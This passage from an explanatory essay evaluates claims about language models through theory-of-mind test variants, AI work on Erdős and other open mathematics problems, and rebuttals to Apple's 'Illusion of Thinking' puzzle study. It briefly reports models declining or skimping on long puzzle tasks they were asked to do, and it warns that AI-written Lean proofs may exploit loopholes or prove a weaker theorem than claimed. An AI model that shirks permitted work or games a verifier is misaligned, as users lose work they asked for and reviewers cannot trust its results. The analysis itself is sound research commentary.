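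Altered questions can also reveal an ability that the original question hid. In a test of faux pas, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, which counted as wrong. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right, so its earlier errors came from avoiding a definite answer.

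LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original faux pas test, where the correct answer is always that the speaker didn't know. Researchers then rewrote the stories so that the speaker's remark implied that they did know. In one, a woman at a school reunion asks a former classmate whether he still writes poetry. LLaMA2's answers did not change to match, so its high score probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

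### What else the questions measure

Ullman later helped write a broader critique of these tests, including his own. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree partly because some want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others want to know whether it reaches them in the same way. GPT-4's scores on standard stories are good evidence that it gives the same answers, and most of the altered questions are meant to test how it reaches them.

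A model may pass or fail a theory-of-mind question for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. It might predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. It might also fail an altered story because the story is longer, involves an unfamiliar object, or contains an odd detail. For example, readers told that Sam cannot smell what is in the bag may suspect that the writer included this detail for a reason, and that Sam has to rely on the label.

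Hu and colleagues recommend listing the extra demands of each question, adding controls for them, and measuring how well people do instead of assuming they will be nearly perfect. They also warn about "training away", a kind of contamination in which a company keeps adding published trick questions to its training data.

### Reasoning models on new alterations

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tried to reduce that risk by writing new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with reasoning on and off. They used only two questions per alteration, or 14 in all.

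Ten of the questions covered labeled containers and the version where someone tells the character about the move. Claude earned all 10 points on these with reasoning and 7 without. The other three models scored between 8.5 and 9. Reasoning seems to help, but ten questions are too few to show how much. The scoring was also lenient, because a model could earn half a point by correcting itself when asked why. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label he had just put on a box of toys, then reversed its answer when asked to explain.

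The other four questions covered transparent containers and the word "on" in the moved-object story. Every model scored zero on all four, except that GPT-5 got two half marks on the transparent containers. Claude's reasoning summary for one of these questions described it as a "classic false belief task", and Claude then gave the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene.

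That may be right, but people had failed the same two kinds of alteration.

| Change to the moved-object story | GPT-4 (Shapira and colleagues) | People (Strachan and colleagues) | Reasoning models (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | Passed | Passed |
| Containers are transparent | 0% | Failed | Failed, with half marks for GPT-5 |
| Object is on the container, not in it | 0% | Failed | Failed |
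| Someone tells the character about the move | 83.3% | Passed | Passed |
| Question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% | Passed | Not included |

The studies used different stories, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4, for example, passed most of Shapira's stories in which someone tells the character about the move, but failed Strachan's. The failures that remain in reasoning models aren't yet evidence that they lack a theory of mind, because nobody would draw that conclusion about people who made the same errors. To find a real difference, someone would need to give people de Haan's stories.

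### Other evidence on later models

Results on other kinds of test are mixed. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models and people can make someone hold a particular belief by planning and acting instead of talking. When the belief was false, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%, going by the reported differences between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 47% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34%. Anyone who concluded from the transparent-bag question that language models can't handle beliefs would have badly underestimated GPT-5 at a skill that matters for deception.

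Models are weaker at other theory-of-mind abilities. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading vision-language models on two tasks. The first required them to account for what another person can and can't see. Without written reasoning, the models answered from their own viewpoint on 78% of trials, as children tend to, though several improved substantially with it. In the second task, which used animations of moving triangles, the models attributed less intention to the shapes than typical adults do. No model came closest to typical adults on both tasks. People who do well on one theory-of-mind test often do well on others, but a model's result on one test isn't good evidence of how it will do on another.

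Researchers have also started to look for the method models use, as Hu and colleagues wanted. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. One group of its attention components registers when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a separate group retrieves the answer. The model uses the same mechanism for out-of-date photographs and mistaken people. The mechanism is neither memorization nor a dedicated system for reasoning about minds, although Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs. Using one mechanism for both might help explain the failures above, since a photograph stays out of date while a person who walks back into the room can look around, but this is only a guess.

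In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues applied a stricter test by looking for a coherent model of how mental states cause behavior. They concluded that GPT-4o, now an old model, did not have one, even though language models do well on benchmarks. Their conclusion is compatible with Kosinski's scores, because a system can answer correctly without representing minds as people are thought to.

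### When a failure shows that success was shallow

Failure on an altered question is most informative when the alteration makes the question no harder. Renaming Sam, swapping popcorn with chocolate or adding a space leaves the reasoning unchanged, so a model that then fails was relying on something incidental. GPT-3.5 failed when a space was added, while GPT-4 handled the swaps in most of Kosinski's tasks.

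Many alterations add a new element to the story. Before calling the earlier success shallow, a tester has to show that people pass the same altered stories in the same words, and that the model can handle the new element elsewhere, for example by answering correctly when asked whether Sam can see through the bag. If it can't, the altered story may have tested its knowledge of plastic rather than its theory of mind.

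Adding a sentence that states a missing inference is the best way to find out what an altered story requires. If that sentence restores the model's score and a control sentence of the same length doesn't, the model probably failed at that inference. The failure counts against its theory of mind if the model didn't connect seeing with knowing, even if it did everything else correctly, but not if it only missed that glass is transparent, which is a gap in its knowledge of physics.

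On this evidence, the first claim about GPT-3.5 was seriously overstated. GPT-4 had a strong tendency to assume the usual ending, but it could sometimes use what a story states about a character's knowledge, so calling its success pure pattern matching understates its ability.

The cause of a failure may matter much less to someone deciding whether to deploy a system. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably apply the strictest possible test to a product that could cause emotional or physical harm. A chatbot that misjudges what a distressed user knows can do the same damage whether the error comes from poor theory of mind or from a poor understanding of physical facts, such as that people can see through transparent plastic.

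## Checking that a result is new: AI and the Erdős problems

Altered questions can expose a model that repeats answers from memory. In research mathematics, a repeated answer may be correct, but it is a problem if someone announces it as a discovery. The best-known case involves problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of questions scattered through his papers and letters. They range from curiosities to questions central to their fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected more than a thousand of them on his Erdős Problems website, where he marks each one as open or solved.

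### What "open" meant

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing Bloom's site one evening in October 2025. He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of Problem 339, a question about sums of whole numbers, and it found a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, then had GPT-5 look for solutions to every problem marked open.

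Sellke announced solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others, which was accurate but easy to misread. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. "Found" can mean either located or worked out, but because Weil called the problems "previously unsolved", his post could only mean that GPT-5 had worked out the solutions itself, which was false. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

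Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

A month later, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Bubeck, the lead author of "Sparks of AGI", was by then at OpenAI. The paper lists ten published solutions and partial progress on ten other problems, not eleven. It defines "open" as meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

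### The search was still useful

Bloom's correction showed that the ten solutions weren't new, but they were real, and some had been very hard to find. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 others cite. The 1984 paper that settles Problem 515 never mentions Erdős and uses different vocabulary, so a keyword search would probably have missed it. The answer to Problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relies on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

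GPT-5 also did a little mathematics on Problem 750. The problem asks for a certain kind of network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. A 1982 paper had proved a slightly different result, that nearly all of the m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger group must contain nearly half the points, which partially answers the question. This step is easy, but an ordinary search engine would not have supplied it.

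GPT-5 had returned references to other people's papers, and Weil, not the model, presented the results as new. Olson (2025) missed this distinction in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, which said that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own".

### The first original solutions

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977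 paper. Barreto, who had now made this mistake twice, asked the site's members to put more effort into searching the literature.

Quanta Magazine reports in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) that by January 4, 2026, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes the problem as minor and says it was solved with known methods. Another AI solution from that month, to Problem 397, turned out to answer a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

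Google DeepMind ran a more systematic search of 700 problems marked open and sorted the results by novelty. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that, of the 13 problems resolved, five had solutions that seemed new and eight had solutions already in the literature. Quanta Magazine gives the split as four and nine, possibly because an older proof of one problem was found later. On either count, most of the 13 had already been solved.

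Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public web page to track what AI had contributed to each Erdős problem. Drawing on that page, Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October. Most of that help was literature search. In many cases, models had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

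Novelty and human help vary separately, so a single label such as "solved by AI" hides a lot.

| Problem | What the AI contributed | Earlier solution | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 339 | Found a paper | Yes | Asked for a search and checked the result |
| 848 | One new idea | None known | Earlier suggestions from three commenters, and the finished solution |
| 333 | A proof | Yes, by Erdős in 1977 | Chose the problem and wrote the prompts |
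| 728 | A proof | None found | Chose the problem and wrote the prompts |
| Unit distance | A counterexample | None known | Nine mathematicians checked and simplified it |

The last row contains the first historically significant result on the list. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it, using tools from a distant branch of number theory. Within days, mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems.

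### From minor problems to famous ones

By the end of 2026, the results included solutions to some of the best-known problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These included the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Problems this famous are much less likely than the lesser Erdős problems to have a forgotten solution, because specialists would know about it.

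In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes most of the results as general proofs and counts only 78 counterexamples to conjectures, or 21% of the problems.

A count of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all the problems it tried. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a controlled test, gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to attempt 68 open Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Solving two is impressive because experts had failed on all 68, but people who read only the announcements would probably have guessed a much higher number.

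Bloom was right in October 2025, and Weil's post is still false. But Bloom's correction concerned ten old results and gave no evidence about whether GPT-5 or its successors could produce new ones. Olson took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Such inferences can turn a sound correction into complacency, and the first original solution came less than three months later.

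Careful expert judgments went out of date almost as fast. In November 2025 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote in his contribution to the OpenAI paper that language models were not yet likely to come up with the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Six months later, after reading the unit distance proof, he wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

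### Looking for an earlier solution

The easiest check is to ask a model to find an existing solution, in a separate session from the one that produced the proof. Sawhney and Sellke told GPT-5 in their prompts to search despite the "open" label. The search should cover other fields' terminology, other languages, contest problems and the proposer's own papers, since earlier solutions have turned up in all of them. After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began posting searches that had found nothing. Bubeck and colleagues call such a result a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists, soft because a search can miss things.

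Whoever maintains the list of problems should also hear about a result before the public does. One message to Bloom would have prevented Weil's mistake. Bloom also knows how the problems are meant to be read, because Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. A proof of some other version might be new only because nobody was interested in that version.

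Even a proof that a model appears to work out itself can be an old one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they themselves found a construction that matched the bound exactly. Then they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same bound, with the same proof, nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon. A new query to GPT-5 Pro found his paper, but by then they knew what to look for.

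It is easier to tell whether a model derived an answer or retrieved it when the answer is newer than the training data. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent optimization paper, which proved a result for step sizes up to 1/L, where L is a fixed property of the function. The model raised the limit to 1.5/L. This was not new, because the paper's second version had already reached 1.75/L. But the model's proof was quite different from the published one, and Bubeck inspected its reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web. This is good evidence that the model derived the result.

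The record of human input should include who chose the problem, what prompts they wrote, how many attempts they made and who repaired the proof. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results and named no human authors on any of them. For the other results, outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean, the computer-checked language used for the Riemann hypothesis proof, is the best available test of whether a proof is correct. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before it can be trusted, because an AI system may exploit a loophole and Lean itself had recently had a bug that affected its soundness.

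The day after Levent Alpöge released his proof, volunteers had carried out those tests on all 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
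3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

The third test matters because Lean code can be correct but prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

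A proof checker can't show who had an idea first. OpenAI supplied Lean certificates for all ten results it announced in August 2026, but researchers in the field still raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work, which a literature search couldn't have settled either. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about his own progress with Alpöge and his dealings with OpenAI. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects, but Lean couldn't determine how to divide the credit.

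The same announcement also raised the question of how important the result was. The blog described the result as a solution to one of the Millennium problems, a set of famous prize questions. Liu points out that OpenAI had proved a version with an added external force, which mathematicians find less interesting and expected to be much easier. Similarly, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions. Their counterexample is correct and new, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

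## Checking the critique itself: studies that said models cannot reason

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and reported a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain point. Many readers took their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), as proof that language models can't reason.

The paper was a deflationary follow-up to companies' claims for reasoning models. Its own claims about what models can't do need the same checks as claims about what they can do, and so do the replies to it, including one that began as a joke.

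### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the usual mathematics tests were contaminated. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American school contest, than on the 2024 edition, but models scored lower, perhaps because they had trained on the older questions. Puzzles avoid some of this problem, and a researcher can make them harder one piece at a time without changing the rules. The team used four:

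- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway house. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a line with one gap between them. They have to swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other color.
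- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, along with versions of each that did not reason before answering. Some also used OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

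On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Their reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped.

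Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is much more cautious than their title, "The Illusion of Thinking", and they also conceded that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning. But "fundamental" is still a strong word, and most people who repeated the claim kept it and dropped the "may be".

### What the Tower of Hanoi numbers can explain

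To move n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest one, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

moves = 2^n − 1

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move. The last column below, calculated separately, gives the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

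| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

With 13 or more disks, the answer doesn't fit within the 64,000-token output limit, so failures there aren't evidence about the models' reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 4% of the limit, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse.

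To see why the models reasoned less on bigger puzzles, Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran part of the experiment and read the answers. From nine disks upward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then print a wrong list of moves without working through it. The newer Claude Opus 4 often declined to try, and called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, quotes a similar objection from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who thinks eight disks and ten disks aren't really the same test, because the model works through the algorithm with eight but looks for a way to avoid doing so with ten.

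This explanation for the drop in effort is much more ordinary than a fundamental limit, and reading a few dozen answers would have revealed it. But it doesn't show that the models could have finished if they had tried.

Small errors can also add up, as in the 100-step task discussed under emergent abilities. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first mistake usually came early, at around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten disks. They are right that this rules out the token limit, but a small, steady error rate would also produce an early first mistake. They also found it odd that a model could fail before move 50 with 12 disks but get past move 100 with ten. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong would fail within the first 50 moves 39% of the time and get through the first 100 without error 37% of the time, so both should happen often.

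A steady error rate doesn't fully explain the results, though. With a 1% chance of error per move, Claude would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but it solved that one almost every time. Its errors must have become more frequent as the puzzles grew. One possible reason is self-conditioning, in which a model that has made a mistake makes more because the mistake is now part of the text it is continuing. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) credit this explanation to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

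Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in picking each token causes the errors. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off and reported that it collapsed at roughly the same points in all four puzzles. That holds for the Tower of Hanoi, where the collapse point moved from nine disks to eight. In Blocks World, by their own figures, it moved from 30 blocks to four. A collapse point that shifts that far with one setting is hard to describe as a fundamental limit of the model.

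### River crossings that nobody could make

A boat that holds three people can get at most five pairs of actors and agents across the river. A boat for two can take at most three pairs, and a boat for four can take any number. Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat at three as they added pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. The models scored zero on these puzzles, as would a model that correctly answered "this has no solution".

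The team dropped these puzzles from the revised paper, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs. That understates the problem, because those puzzles have no solution. The team still has a decent defense of the main result, because the models mostly failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved with a two-person boat in only 11 crossings.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple's team had not tested, had little trouble with the puzzles that used two-person boats. The early collapse was therefore real for the models Apple tested, but it didn't apply to all reasoning models, even in mid-2025.

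Their most quoted result is that Gemini could also get 100 pairs across. (They wrote "over 100" in the abstract, but their largest test had exactly 100.) This is less impressive than it sounds, because those pairs had a boat for four, which allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and so on until everybody is over. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the rule about rivals never matters. For 100 pairs, the routine takes 197 crossings. It doesn't work with a boat for three, which can't carry two pairs, and Gemini did worst with just five pairs and a boat that size.

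The original chart made the models look worse than they were by treating puzzle size as difficulty, but the 100-pair result can easily lead readers to overestimate them. Gemini kept up a simple pattern for about 200 moves on the large puzzle. That is notable because an earlier paper reported collapse within a dozen moves, but it isn't evidence of deep planning.

### The rebuttal that was meant as a joke

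Lawsen's paper appeared within days of Apple's and spread widely, partly because its first version listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author. According to the second version, Lawsen had the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the impossible river crossings, while Claude did most of the writing. Claude is no longer listed as an author because the hosting site doesn't allow AI authors.

The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's account of learning that "obvious satire" looked just like papers other people submit in earnest. Many readers did not know this. In November 2025 the data scientist Hongsup Shin (2025) corrected a blog post that presented the paper as genuine research from Anthropic. In March 2026 Pushkin and Abbé, one of whose affiliations is Apple, still cited it as evidence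 that models can write a program to solve the puzzle.

The paper's origin is a reason to check its arguments, but it doesn't determine whether they are right. The point about River Crossing is right, and anyone can confirm it by hand or with a short program. The argument about output limits has held up much less well. The first version stated that a move takes five tokens, but its formulas used ten. It also assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models had failed. Other readers pointed out that models don't repeat the list this way.

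With that assumption removed, the limit rises to 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapse well before it. The second version proposes instead that the models choose to stop early, but states that "the high-level conclusion remains unchanged". Shojaee and colleagues wrote much the same about their core findings after dropping the impossible puzzles, as Kosinski had after each revision of his theory-of-mind test. A conclusion can still hold after losing some of its evidence, but the new explanation, that models decide to stop rather than run out of room, needs its own test.

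Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and they succeeded with "very high accuracy". He doesn't give the number of trials and admits there were too few for a proper statistical sample. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model without the tools it comes with.

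Both positions are reasonable because they address different claims. Apple's team wanted to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, and letting it write a program wouldn't test that. Someone who wants to know what a product can do, or what harm it could do, has to test it with tools.

Marcus correctly argued in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that a rebuttal with so many errors didn't refute the paper. But he also wrote that language models were great on familiar problems with no wrinkles and "suspect" on anything else, and cited a test of hard programming problems on which they scored zero. Models have since earned a gold-medal score at the 2026 programming Olympiad and produced original proofs of Erdős problems, so both his summary and the test result are out of date.

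### One move at a time

To test whether long answers were the problem, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting a fresh prompt from each position it reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They struggled with as few as four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without ever finishing.

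This is the best evidence that Apple's team had found a real weakness, though it comes from one model and ten attempts at each size. A system with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

A few months later, in November 2025, a system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new position.

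For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model had become confused. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

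Without voting, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of making a million moves without a mistake. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, that chance rises to 99.9%, according to the formula. With the same rule but 99% accuracy per move, it is only 34%, so even this method needs a fairly reliable model.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests that the earlier models struggled more with the growing length of their own work than with the puzzle. But people had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed the position to the next step. The result is strong evidence that language models can be part of a system that executes long procedures, but very little evidence about whether a model could plan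 the solution or carry it out alone.

Voting also depends on the right answer being the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé found that this condition fails in Checker Jumping, a puzzle that takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each color. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few "hard steps", where adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. Different models had trouble with different steps, which suggests that the difficulty came from the models rather than the puzzle.

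The method lets the model look several moves ahead whenever its votes disagree, so that a bad move may become apparent. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each color, which take 195 moves. When it considered only single moves, it failed beyond 11 of each color. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four of each color, or 24 moves.

Part of that improvement may come from better instructions. Shojaee and colleagues reported that supplying an algorithm for Checker Jumping didn't help, and took this as a sign that models can't execute even prescribed steps. But the algorithm in their appendix is a search that tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it would still have to search. Pushkin and Abbé gave their models the actual strategy. By the end of 2026, neither o4-mini nor GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, was near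 the frontier, so current models may well do better.

### Altered word problems and planning

"The Illusion of Thinking" shares four of its six authors with GSM-Symbolic, an earlier study from 2024 that altered grade-school math problems. Chan, who strongly criticized "The Illusion of Thinking", counts part of the earlier study among the better critiques because it showed that changing how a problem is presented can greatly affect a model's answer. He adds that models seem to be getting harder to trick, and that people are also sensitive to framing.

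Studies of this kind are statistically weak when they rely on small drops in score. A model that can solve 80% of such problems will typically score anywhere from 76% to 84% on a set of 100 by luck alone, so a five-point drop when somebody changes the names and numbers may be due to chance. A 30-point drop on the same number of questions would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

The claim that language models can't plan has a better record of correction because the researchers who made it tested it again. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues called their 2022 paper "Large language models still can't plan". Two years later they tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In that paper's title, they repeated the claim about ordinary models and asked whether reasoning models could do better. Shojaee and colleagues summarize the result as a significant improvement over earlier models.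 Planning tests had used Blocks World puzzles with as few as three to five blocks. In Apple's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 with its usual settings didn't fail completely until the puzzles had 30 blocks.

### Recurring faults in deflationary studies

Most of the faults in these studies are cheap to catch before publication.

| Fault | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible questions | Six pairs in a boat for three | Solve every question with an ordinary program first |
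| Output limits read as inability | Thirteen disks in 64,000 tokens | Work out the length of the shortest correct answer |
| Instructions that don't match the scoring | A Blocks World prompt that, according to Lawsen, asked for the shortest solution when any valid one would pass | Read the prompt as if it were an exam question |
| Unread answers | Models that gave the algorithm and declined to write out the moves | Read a sample of failures at each size |
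| No human comparison | All four of Apple's puzzles | Give people the same puzzles and the same rules |
| Weak or old models | A result for one cheap model reported as a result for "AI" | Name the model and date, and retest before repeating the claim |
| "Cannot" inferred from "did not" | A collapse in five models described as a fundamental barrier | Look for conditions under which they succeed |

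The lack of a human comparison matters. Chan admits that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake and would write a program instead, but nobody would conclude from this that he can't reason. People might do better than the models, particularly with a pencil and real disks, but Apple's team didn't test this.

Showing that models cannot do something, rather than that they did not, takes either a proof or a long record of failed attempts to overcome the problem. Even a proof may cover less than people think. In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The result helped bring on a slump in AI research, but networks with more layers can compute the function easily. Chan thinks a good critique should also explain why the limitation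 affects the things models are already good at and why further work won't remove it, but "The Illusion of Thinking" explains neither.

### Whether fragile behavior shows that there is no mind

Some critics go further and argue that language models have no beliefs, knowledge or other mental states. *Deflating Deflationism*, discussed earlier in connection with "strawberry", examines two arguments for this view and finds neither conclusive.

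If a model seems to understand a story but fails when the bag in it is made transparent, it may never have understood the story. Such a failure can be a good reason to withdraw a particular claim, such as that GPT-3.5 reasons about beliefs as a nine-year-old does. It is a much weaker reason to deny that the model has any mental states, because people's abilities are patchy too. Many of the people in Strachan's study also failed the transparent-container story. To argue that fragility shows the absence of a mind, a critic needs a standard of robustness that people meet and models don't.

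The other argument is that a model learns to predict the next word, so we can explain its apparent beliefs as predictions about text. This does weaken the evidence from what a model says about itself, because a model trained on human writing would talk about its beliefs and wants whether or not it had any. But knowing how a system was trained doesn't settle what it learned. Sahin and colleagues found a mechanism for handling out-of-date photographs and mistaken people in a model that had learned by predicting text. Whether such a mechanism amounts to anything like belief depends on what a belief is, and people disagree about that even for animals.

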